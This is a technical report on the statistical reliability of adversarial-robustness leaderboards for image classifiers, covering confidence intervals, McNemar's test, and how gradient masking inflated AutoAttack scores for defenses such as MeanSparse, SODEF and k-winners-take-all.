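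This experiment is the most direct measurement here of test-point overfitting in robust accuracy, but it covers only the choice of checkpoint within a single training run. Successive checkpoints make similar mistakes, which limits how far their scores can differ by chance. Years of choosing architectures, losses and training data by test score could have a larger effect. The experiment also used the same kind of attack on both sets of images, so it couldn't detect overfitting to the attack.

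### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for robust accuracy on fresh images are scarce. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) has the newest. It adapts one pretrained network in three ways: training all its weights, training a small set of added weights (LoRA), and training only the roughly 5% of weights that adversarial examples affect most. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

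| Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.60% | 25.05% | 22.54% |
| LoRA | 41.58% | 27.10% | 23.32% |
| Selected 5% | 44.41% | 28.20% | 24.30% |

Training all the weights beats LoRA by two points on CIFAR-10 but loses by two on CIFAR-10.1. LoRA's lead on CIFAR-10.1 is only about 41 of roughly 2,000 images, but LoRA also leads on 10,000 images from CINIC-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the change of order is probably real. It doesn't necessarily come from reuse of the test set, since training all the weights may fit CIFAR-10's training images more closely. These results cover only three versions of one network, scored without AutoAttack, so they can't settle the question for a leaderboard.

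Other recent work does not run the experiment needed. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) runs AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but appears to report only ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and its successor, CIFAR-10.2. Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for robust accuracy, since Li and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two under dataset shift for CIFAR-10 models. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network with the highest ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 had the lowest robust accuracy there. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) runs AutoAttack on corrupted ImageNet images rather than a new test set, and it compares only a few methods, whose scores differ by less than a point.

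A proper replication would test RobustBench's current entries on at least 10,000 fresh images, using the four-way comparison of images and attacks described earlier.

CIFAR-10.1 isn't ideal for testing whether robustness rankings hold on new images, because it is small and may overlap with training data. Many robust models trained on an extra 500,000 images from Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied CIFAR-10.1, so some may already have trained on CIFAR-10.1 images. A replication would have to check for overlap before treating the images as new.

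## How small a difference a robustness leaderboard can detect

On a test set as small as CIFAR-10.1, chance can move a score by two points. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images give a more precise score, but among the top 70 entries on the main leaderboard, half of all adjacent pairs differ by at most 22 images. Whether a gap that small reflects a real difference in robustness depends on how much scores vary by chance and how often the two models fail on the same images.

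### The standard error of one score

With the model and the attack fixed, each test image counts as 1 or 0. If the attack fails on a share p of all images from the same source, the score on n randomly drawn images typically misses p by one standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model at 70% on 10,000 images, this is √(0.21/10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the score is 70% ± 0.9. (The 1.4-point bound given earlier for a single model is wider because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the value of p.)

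| Test images | Standard error at 70% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.65 points | ±1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 0.92 points | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | ±2.8 points |
| 512 | 2.03 points | ±4.0 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images, and each of them costs an attack.

### Why many papers test on fewer images

Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single V100 data-center GPU. It took 11.8 hours on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity and 15.1 hours on another network under L2. It takes less time on less robust models. Testing on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so the ImageNet leaderboard uses a fixed random sample of 5,000.

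Papers on purification defenses, which use a generative model to clean each image before classifying it, often use the smallest samples. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. This process is slow and an attacker has to repeat it many times, so the paper measures robust accuracy on 512 images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which presents a later purification defense, uses 512 for the same reason. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that running AutoAttack on one diffusion defense took nearly 25 hours.

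Other researchers cut the test down too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a privacy study that measures robustness among other things, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, leaves out FAB, and shortens the attacks from 100 steps to 40. Using fewer images can raise or lower a score, while shortening an attack can generally only raise it.

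The DiffPure paper re-tested older models on the same 512 images and concluded that most scores changed little. For ten of those models, the leaderboard gives AutoAttack scores on all 10,000 test images. Their scores on the 512 images range from 0.1 points lower to 3.0 points higher than their leaderboard scores, and are 1.3 points higher on average. Chance could explain all of these differences, but they are large enough to change the ranking. One model beat another by 62.11% to 61.72% on the small sample, a lead of two images, but trails it by 71 images on the full test set.

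Re-testing the older models was right, because comparing a score from 512 images with one from the leaderboard would have added about a point of chance error. The reported margins can also mislead. DiffPure's own score is 70.64% ± 0.39, while the random choice of 512 images gives a margin of ±3.9. *Divide and Conquer* reports the standard deviation over three runs, which captures randomness in the defense and the attack but not in the choice of images, since every run uses the same ones.

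### Neighboring entries in the CIFAR-10 table

In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, the top 70 entries have best-known robust accuracies between 52.48% and 73.71%. Only five of the 69 gaps between adjacent entries exceed 0.9 percentage points.

| Ranks | Gap |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.51 points |
| 5 and 6 | 0.98 points |
| 14 and 15 | 1.21 points |
| 24 and 25 | 0.98 points |
| 36 and 37 | 1.03 points |

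If the scores come from separate samples of images, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 1.27 points, because both scores vary and the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large. Among adjacent ranks, only 2 and 3 differ by more than that. The 16 entries from rank 38 to rank 53 lie within 1.43 points of one another, although they include networks of very different sizes and designs.

These counts are probably still correct, since *VanillaBench* listed no newer entries in July.

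### Comparing two models on the same images

The test for separate samples is too strict here because every model on the leaderboard is tested on the same 10,000 photographs. If those photographs happen to be easy or hard, the shared effect on two models' scores cancels out when they are compared. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

McNemar's test uses just those images. Let b be the number that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only model B does. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and b − c has a standard deviation of about √(b + c). The difference is significant at the 5% level if

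$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96$$

*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) illustrates why the overlap matters. One classifier beats its rival on 2% of the test data and ties on the rest. Another wins on 30% and loses on 28%. Both lead by two percentage points. On 1,000 images, dividing the lead by the square root of the number of images where the two classifiers differ gives 20/√20 = 4.5 in the first case and 20/√580 = 0.8 in the second, which is indistinguishable from chance.

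On the leaderboard, rank 4 has 71.07% and rank 5 has 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. This difference is significant only if √(b + c) is below 38/1.96, which means the two models disagree on at most about 376 images, or 3.8% of the test set. A one-sided test, which Yadav and Bottou use for comparing classifiers, would allow about 534. The two percentages don't determine b + c, the number of images on which the models disagree. If the models' errors were independent, that number would be about 4,100.

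| Images on which two models disagree | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 points |
| 376 | 0.38 points |
| 1,000 | 0.62 points |
| 2,000 | 0.88 points |
| 4,200 (independent errors at 70%) | 1.27 points |

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran APGD with the DLR loss on 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. All 17 withstood the attack on 3,319 images and all 17 failed on 2,471. On the other 4,210, some models withstood it and others failed. Each of those images separates at least 16 of the 136 possible pairs of models, so the average pair must have different results on at least 495 images. Some of that comes from differences in overall accuracy, which ranged from 47% to 64%. The models at ranks 4 and 5 are much more alike, since both are large networks with related architectures and both were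 trained on 50 million synthetic images.

Another estimate comes from Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, which trained 60,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Errors on different images were nearly independent. If they are treated as fully independent, the number of errors has a standard deviation of 14.5 images, and two of these networks disagree on about 2 × 14.5², or 420 images. That is already more than 376, even though the two networks share one recipe and have 94% accuracy. Two separately designed networks at 71% under attack have many more borderline images to disagree on, so the lead of rank 4 over rank 5 is probably not significant.

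If every pair of neighbors in the top 70 disagreed on 500 images, 18 of the 69 gaps would be significant. If they disagreed on 1,000, about ten would be. Finding the actual number requires knowing which images each model got right, but the table gives only percentages. Anyone can produce these per-image results for models in the public collection, but doing so takes half a GPU-day or more per model. It would take far less compute for the maintainers to publish them with every entry as 10,000 zeros and ones, one per image.

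### Power and exaggerated leads

A threshold for significance is lower than the lead that a test can reliably detect. If the true lead is exactly at the threshold, the measured lead will fall short about half the time. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend choosing a test set large enough to find a real difference at least 80% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest lead that meets this standard:

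$$\text{smallest detectable lead}=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here d is the share of test items on which the two models disagree. When d is 5%, the smallest detectable lead is about 0.6 points on 10,000 images and 2.8 points on 512. In the audit, with test sets of equal size, a 3.0-point gain between systems that rarely disagreed was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more.

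Card and colleagues looked at published improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Most of these improvements were reported without a significance test, and they estimated that only about half would have passed one. For the two GLUE test sets closest in size to CIFAR-10's, they estimated that the smallest detectable improvement over the best model was just under 0.7 points.

Statistically significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the difference between defenses. If two defenses are tested on 512 images and disagree on 5% of them, one has to lead by about two percentage points for the difference to be significant. If its true lead is half a point, any test of that size that finds a significant lead will overstate it by a factor of about four or more. This is a reason to be skeptical of large gains measured on small subsets, even when they are significant.

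### Test images, attack seeds and training seeds

Besides the choice of images, a score can also depend on AutoAttack's random choices of starting points and of the squares that Square Attack tries. Croce and colleagues repeated the whole suite with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of the score was between 0.000 and 0.018 points, less than two images on CIFAR-10. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) found about 0.01 points for a different attack on four robust models. This variation is negligible beside the other sources, and even a change of library versions can have a larger effect. Croce and colleagues saw ordinary accuracy on their 5,000 ImageNet images shift by up to 0.16 points between versions of the same libraries, so they fixed the versions.

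Training is less repeatable. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), robust accuracy under 100-step PGD had a standard deviation of 0.18 points across five runs of standard adversarial training on a small CIFAR-10 network, and 0.13 points with the paper's own method. Training methods that use less compute can vary more. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the AutoAttack scores of single-step methods had spreads of about 0.1 to 0.9 points over three seeds, among the networks that didn't collapse.

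| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Choice of 10,000 test images, at 70% | 0.46 points |
| Random choices in AutoAttack | at most 0.02 points |
| Training seed, multi-step adversarial training | 0.13 to 0.18 points |

The training seed matters to someone asking which training method is better, as most leaderboard readers seem to be, but someone choosing between two finished networks can ignore it. A leaderboard entry usually represents one trained network. If the figure of 0.18 applies, two single runs of the same method will differ by more than 0.5 points about one time in twenty. Of the 69 gaps between adjacent entries in the top 70, 53 are smaller than 0.5 points. The 0.18 figure comes from one small network, so it's only a rough guide to the large ones at the top.

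Part of this variation is also luck with the test images. The accuracy of Jordan's ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the CIFAR-10 test set, but Jordan estimated a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points over the whole distribution. Almost all of the difference between a good run and a bad one therefore came from which test images each happened to get right.

### Many comparisons and the best of many runs

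At a 5% significance level, about one in twenty comparisons between equally robust models will show a "significant" difference by chance. If all 70 top models were equally robust, testing the 69 neighboring pairs would produce three or four such differences on average, and testing all 2,415 pairs would produce about 120. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 69 comparisons, the ratio in McNemar's test must exceed about 3.4 instead of 1.96. The difference between ranks 4 and 5 would then be significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 126 images.

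*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters for harmful prompts using McNemar's test on all 45 pairs, with the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons to 0.05/45, or 0.0011. The same could be done for image classifiers once per-image results exist. The correction assumes that someone fixed the list of comparisons in advance, which is hardly true of a leaderboard that designers consult as they work. The bounds for that case are much looser.

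Picking the best of several runs also creates a lead by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.18 points, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 0.28 points, and the best of 50 by about 0.40, which is more than the gap between ranks 4 and 5. Few teams could train a network of that size 50 times, but doing so for the small networks further down the table would take little compute.

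Jordan tested whether such a lead carries over to new images by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best network on the first half was below average on the second. So for ordinary accuracy, the lead gained by picking the best seed comes almost entirely from overfitting to the test images. Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Adversarial training might resemble either case, so more of a seed's lead could carry over there, especially with single-step methods, where some runs collapse.

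### What the interval leaves out

None of these calculations accounts for the attack gap. The upper end of the interval is still useful, because attacks give an upper bound on exact robust accuracy. If a model fixed in advance scores 70% on 10,000 images, its exact robust accuracy over the distribution is at most about 70.9%, with 97.5% confidence. But the lower end, 69.1%, doesn't limit how low the exact figure could be.

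A robustness score can be wrong by far more than its error margin. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) attacked DiffPure with PGD on CIFAR-10, using two ways of computing the gradient through the cleaning process. Robust accuracy was 74.38% ± 1.03 with one and 46.84% ± 1.44 with the other. The first score was therefore at least 27 points too high, though its margin was only about one point.

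McNemar's test has the same limitation. A significant result shows that one model withstands AutoAttack on more images than another, but that makes it more robust only if the two models have similar attack gaps. For example, the network ranked second on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, while the leader scores 73.71%. *VanillaBench* ranks models by this score and calls the second-place network the most robust. Its lead of 1.57 points is significant even by the strict test for separate samples. But a version of APGD that uses BPDA lowered that network's score to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the leader's.

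## Leaderboard entries that resisted AutoAttack more than other attacks

Other entries besides that second-place network also have inflated AutoAttack scores. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard, 16 of the 98 defenses have a best-known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score. AutoAttack's gap on each of these models is at least the difference between those two numbers. The difference is between 0.01 and 0.13 points for 11 of them, and the table shows the other five.

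| Defense | Rank | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference | Attack that gave the lower figure | AutoAttack's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 94 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | Square Attack with 30 restarts | yes |
| SODEF | 16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | APGD run on a different model | yes |
| MeanSparse (smaller network) | 7 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | APGD with BPDA | no |
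| MeanSparse (larger network) | 2 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | APGD with BPDA | no |
| MixedNUTS | 6 | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 | the designers' adapted AutoAttack | no |

If AutoAttack alone determined the ranking, the two MeanSparse networks would be first and third, and SODEF fifth.

MixedNUTS had the smallest drop. On CIFAR-100, its designers' own adapted attack lowered robust accuracy only from 41.91% to 41.80%. The defense mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one, mainly to raise accuracy on unattacked images, which is 95.19% compared with the leader's 93.68%.

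### Gains that became losses

MeanSparse and SODEF each add a component to highly ranked models that other teams had already trained adversarially. RobustBench also lists the original models, so we can check whether the component helped. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate table for that dataset.

| Addition and original model | Original, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known | Change under AutoAttack | Change in best known |
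|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on a model by Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | +2.11 | −0.41 |
| SODEF on a model by Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | +4.70 | −2.36 |

On the best-known figures, every component that had seemed to improve robustness instead appears to reduce it. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that the components made the networks less robust, but they remove the leaderboard evidence that the components helped. The comparison seems fair for MeanSparse even though nobody ran BPDA on the original networks, because BPDA only makes a difference when a step in the model blocks gradients, and the original networks have no such step.

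### How MeanSparse hides its gradients

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, argue that small variations in a network's internal features around their averages contribute little to ordinary accuracy but help adversarial changes spread through the network. Their component removes those variations. For a feature with value z, average μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

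$$S(z)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses α, which sets the width of the blocked band. The network needs no retraining.

Suppose a feature averages 2.0 and the band extends 0.5 to either side. If an attack moves the feature from 2.0 to 2.3, the component resets it to 2.0, which is real protection against small changes. If the attack moves it to 2.6, the whole change of 0.6 gets through. But S is flat inside the band, so its gradient there is exactly zero. APGD and FAB therefore get no signal that pushing this feature further would eventually work, and they rely on the features that happen to lie outside their bands.

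BPDA avoids this problem, most naturally by computing gradients as if S returned every value unchanged, so the attack keeps pushing features toward the edges of their bands.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the component masks gradients. They tested it with Square Attack and some adaptive attacks of their own, but not with BPDA. The October 2025 version of their paper still gives 75.28% as a record.

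AutoAttack's warning didn't appear for any of the three MeanSparse networks. The warning depends on Square Attack beating the gradient attacks, and Croce and Hein found Square Attack weak on networks with ordinary adversarial training. If masking weakens the gradient attacks by only two or three points, those attacks can still break nearly every image that Square Attack breaks.

### How SODEF flattens its gradients

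SODEF comes from Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. An ordinary network passes an image's features through a fixed number of layers. A neural ODE instead lets the features z change continuously for a set time T, according to a differential equation that it has learned:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)$$

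Kang and colleagues trained f so that the features of normal images start close to a stable equilibrium. If an attack displaces the features slightly, they drift back toward that equilibrium before the network makes its decision. If the displacement shrinks at a rate λ, the fraction left after time T is e^(−λT), which is less than 1% for λ = 1 and T = 5.

The gradient shrinks by the same factor. A change large enough to move the features out of the stable region can still cause an error, but an attack that starts inside the region has a small gradient to follow and little indication of where the region ends.

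An experiment in the original SODEF paper showed signs of this. Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to a network trained with TRADES and ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks on it, using CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | 14.8 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% | 10.5 points |
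| Targeted FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% | 28.7 points |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% | 3.1 points |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% | 4.1 points |

The three attacks that use gradients became much weaker, while Square Attack hardly changed, so it went from the weakest of the four to the strongest. A real improvement in robustness should weaken all four attacks, though not necessarily equally.

Another experiment used CIFAR-100 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% with T = 6, 30.66% with T = 7 and 78.80% with T = 8, while accuracy on unchanged images stayed at about 88%. The jump of 74 points over two units of time looks more like gradients becoming too small for the attacks to use than a gain in real robustness, although real robustness could also depend on T.

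Kang and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Examples made with PGD on an ordinary network reduced SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 34%, while PGD run directly on SODEF reduced it only to 55.59%. Kang and colleagues said gradient masking might explain why the direct attack was weaker, and noted that SODEF still did better than other neural ODEs.

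Huang, Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for this family of defenses in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They attribute the apparent robustness to numerical solvers that adjust their own step size, which mask the gradients that PGD needs. The solvers did not stop the CW attack or SPSA, which uses no gradients.

### Two transfer attacks with different results

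The SODEF entry on the leaderboard uses the stronger network by Rebuffi and colleagues. With their published code, Kang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack and 73.38% under a transfer attack from the original network. The transfer result seemed to confirm the AutoAttack result, but RobustBench lists only 64.20%, based on AutoAttack combined with another transfer attack from the same original network.

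The two transfer attacks probably differ in which images they covered. Kang and colleagues created their examples by running AutoAttack on the original network. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the image unchanged. It failed on 6,658 of the 10,000 images, so if Kang and colleagues used its output directly, about two-thirds of their "transferred" examples were unmodified images. RobustBench's figure must include successful attacks on at least 238 of those 6,658 images, because SODEF withstands the combined attack on only 6,420.

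Transfer works well here because SODEF keeps the original network's weights fixed, apart from the final layer. An image that distorts the original network's features therefore distorts the input to the neural ODE in the same way. A white-box attacker can remove the added component, run APGD on the remaining network, and use the resulting images against the complete model.

### k-winners-take-all

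The other large gap is for a network that uses k-winners-take-all, an activation function designed to mask gradients. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the paper that introduced the function describes it as one that "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". AutoAttack corrected most of the overestimate in the network's published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but its own estimate was still at least 11.10 percentage points too high.

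Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network from the same paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a published robust accuracy of 50.0%. They started with ordinary PGD and raised the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They plotted the loss close to an image and found that it stayed flat, jumped to a new level after a change of less than 0.1% to the input, then stayed flat again. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current point, so it doesn't show PGD where the loss is higher.

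They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps and reveal the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0.16%. A version without adversarial training fell from 13.1% to zero. RobustBench lists the 0.16% in a note but keeps 7.40% as the best-known figure because the two networks differ. If they are about equally weak, the leaderboard's figure is still several points too high.

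The attack on the ResNet-18 also showed that k-winners-take-all had made adversarial training less effective, since an adversarially trained network without it would have kept much of its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses and found many that combined a new idea with adversarial training and were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation is that the new component makes the attack used in training fail, so the network trains on examples that are too easy. The outcome was the same for MeanSparse, but this explanation can't apply there because MeanSparse involves no further training.

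Another of the thirteen defenses shows how easily gradient masking can happen by accident. It applies log(exp(y)) to the network's output y, which mathematically leaves y unchanged. On a computer, the exponential makes the gradients numerically unstable, so standard attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense by removing that step.

### How well the warning worked

The automatic warning appeared for k-winners-take-all and SODEF but not for MixedNUTS or either MeanSparse network. Croce and colleagues designed the rule around k-winners-take-all, so only the other four networks test it independently, and the warning appeared for one of them. It also did not appear for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table shows the warning for no other defense, so there were no obvious false alarms, but the status of many older entries is unknown.

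Existing kinds of attack were enough to detect these failures, but a person had to notice what was blocking AutoAttack's attacks and run them differently. The lower figures for MeanSparse come from running both of AutoAttack's APGD attacks with a corrected gradient. The lower figure for SODEF comes from running APGD on the original network, and the one for k-winners-take-all comes mainly from running Square Attack with more restarts.

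### Small differences for ordinary adversarial training

A stronger test lowered the robust accuracy of the other 11 entries by an average of only about 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000, and by at most 0.13 points. All 11 networks come from three papers that combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-100, MALT lowered the robust accuracy of two ordinary adversarially trained networks by at most 0.06 points.

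The most thoroughly tested example is the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, a standard target that researchers had attacked for years. By 2021, according to Croce and colleagues, only 0.03 points separated the best published attack on it from the second best, and 0.04 points the second from the third. One would expect gaps this small if the attacks were close to finding every adversarial example that exists.

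Agreement between attacks doesn't prove that a robustness score is accurate, because attacks that follow the same gradients can all miss the same adversarial examples. MultiTargeted and APGD are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. Still, for models trained with ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack's scores appear to be within a few tenths of a point of those from the best available attacks. These models make up most of the leaderboard, and the uncertainty in their scores from the choice of test images is much larger than the known gap between AutoAttack and the best attacks.

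### What equal columns mean

The other 82 defenses have identical figures in both columns. This could mean AutoAttack has found every adversarial example there is to find, or that nobody has submitted a better result.

The three papers that used MultiTargeted account for 12 entries, and the extra attack lowered the score of 11 of them by at least one image. If outsiders had attacked the remaining 82 models with similar effort, and RobustBench had recorded the results, most of those columns would probably also differ by a few images. Exact equality therefore mainly indicates that no one has submitted a further result.

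A missing result from another attack hardly matters for a network with ordinary adversarial training, because it would probably change the score by only a few hundredths of a point. It matters more for unusual designs. The entry at rank 8 combines two networks through a third "mixing" network and has 68.06% in both columns, with no other attack listed. The entry at rank 81 is a network from another of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and it has 43.48% in both columns. This network may not be the version they attacked, but the entry has no reference to their work.

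The known failures don't show how common large gaps are. On the CIFAR-10 table, attacks from outside the design team lowered four scores by 2.18 to 11.10 points. Experts probably chose those models because they looked suspicious, so the same effort on four randomly chosen entries would probably lower their scores much less.

### Tuning, selection or side effect

A defense can get an inflated AutoAttack score because its designers deliberately tuned it to the attacks, because they chose among several versions by score, or because their design causes masking as a side effect.

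The k-winners-take-all defense can't have been tuned to AutoAttack, which appeared in March 2020, after Tramèr and colleagues had published their attack on the defense in February. The defense's designers did mask gradients deliberately, but they said so openly and considered it legitimate.

There is some evidence that SODEF's settings were selected using AutoAttack scores. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack at eight values of T between 1 and 10, then compared SODEF with other models at T = 10, which had the highest score. They had a theoretical reason to expect a larger T to help, but a higher AutoAttack score could result from either a more stable network or unusable gradients. The leaderboard entry may have been set up differently from these CIFAR-100 networks.

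The evidence of selection is clearer for MeanSparse. Amini and colleagues compared values of α by robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, the first attack in AutoAttack. A wider band blocks more gradients, so it can raise that score without making the network more robust. They also kept improving their results after joining the leaderboard. In August 2024, the GitHub user mrteymoorian submitted five MeanSparse networks to RobustBench on the team's behalf, listing AutoAttack as the only evaluation method for each (*New Model: Amini2024MeanSparse*, 2024). One of them, with 72.78% robust accuracy, was an updated version of a network already ranked second. RobustBench still lists 72.08% for MeanSparse on that architecture, apparently from the earlier version.

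Selection may explain only part of the inflation, since any α above zero hides some gradients. To measure selection's share, one could run APGD with and without BPDA at each value of α the designers considered. If the score without BPDA rises with α while the score with BPDA stays level or falls, choosing α by the score without BPDA favored masking. The best α under BPDA might be zero, which would mean leaving the component out.

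That experiment would show whether selection inflated the score, but not whether anyone intended it to. Evidence of intent would have to come from the design process, such as a record of which versions the team tested, in what order and with which attacks. Dropping a version that did better under an adaptive attack for one that did better under AutoAttack would suggest intent. Another sign would be a component that disrupts AutoAttack's settings, such as its schedule of step sizes, but has no effect on similar attacks with other settings.

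Nothing of that kind is known for these defenses. SODEF's gradient masking isn't specific to AutoAttack. It also hindered plain PGD, under which a CIFAR-10 network kept 55.59% accuracy with SODEF and 3.09% without it. MeanSparse's flat band would hinder any attack that follows the model's own gradients. Both teams also released their weights and code and mentioned gradient masking in their papers, which designers trying to hide a weakness would be unlikely to do.

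## Randomized, test-time and detection defenses

Most of the defenses discussed so far are fixed networks that always give the same image the same label. Many other proposed defenses are randomized, run an optimization on each image before classifying it, or can decline to classify an image. RobustBench excludes most of these, but their designers often run AutoAttack on them, and they account for some of the largest known errors in AutoAttack scores.

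### What randomness does to a score

A randomized model adds noise to the image, or picks one of several networks, each time it runs. The randomness interferes with gradient attacks, as explained earlier, and with Square Attack, which decides whether to keep a change to the image by comparing the model's scores before and after it. If the two runs use different noise or different networks, the scores may differ because of that rather than because of the change.

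Robust accuracy also needs a new definition. One option is to average over draws. If f_r is the model with random draw r, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \Pr_r\big[f_r(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Another option is to let the attacker submit the altered image k times and count a single error as a win, which raises each image's probability of a correct answer to the power k. Suppose the model is still right on 80% of runs under the most damaging change. The image then contributes 0.80 to the average score if the attacker has one try, 0.33 with five, and 0.01 with twenty. The right k depends on how many tries a real attacker could make.

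Evaluators can easily confuse the two definitions. If a model errs on an unaltered image once in a thousand runs on average, the probability that it errs at least once in 5,000 runs is above 99%. Counting such an error as a successful attack makes the average-case score too low, while noisy gradients make it too high.

### A front end that masks gradients

The ensemble by Boytsov and colleagues that scored about 91% under AutoAttack combines randomness with gradient masking. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples, with tiny updates and for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser returns each image almost unchanged, so accuracy on normal images barely changes.

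The front end stopped PGD almost completely, although nothing in its design suggests gradient masking. Every step has a usable gradient, and a skip connection adds the front end's input directly to its output, which normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found no infinite or undefined values. The table shows accuracy for a small network (ResNet-18) on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with margins of up to six points.

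| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three networks | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice among three networks with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end blocks PGD but does nothing against Square Attack. Random choice blocks Square Attack but not PGD, because the three networks share an architecture, and a change that fools one tends to fool the others. The model with both components resists both attacks but has almost no robustness. The attack in the last column is a form of BPDA that computes gradients as if the front end weren't there.

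The effect was stronger when the classifier behind the front end had been adversarially trained. With a training budget of 2/255, a single network kept 92.4% accuracy against all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack combined. Square Attack then lowered its accuracy to 41.0%, and an adaptive attack that transferred adversarial images from the classifier alone lowered it to 15.2%. The transfer works because the front end barely changes the images.

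Choosing at random among three such models hid the weakness from Square Attack again.

| Budget used to train the classifiers | Random ensemble under AutoAttack | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

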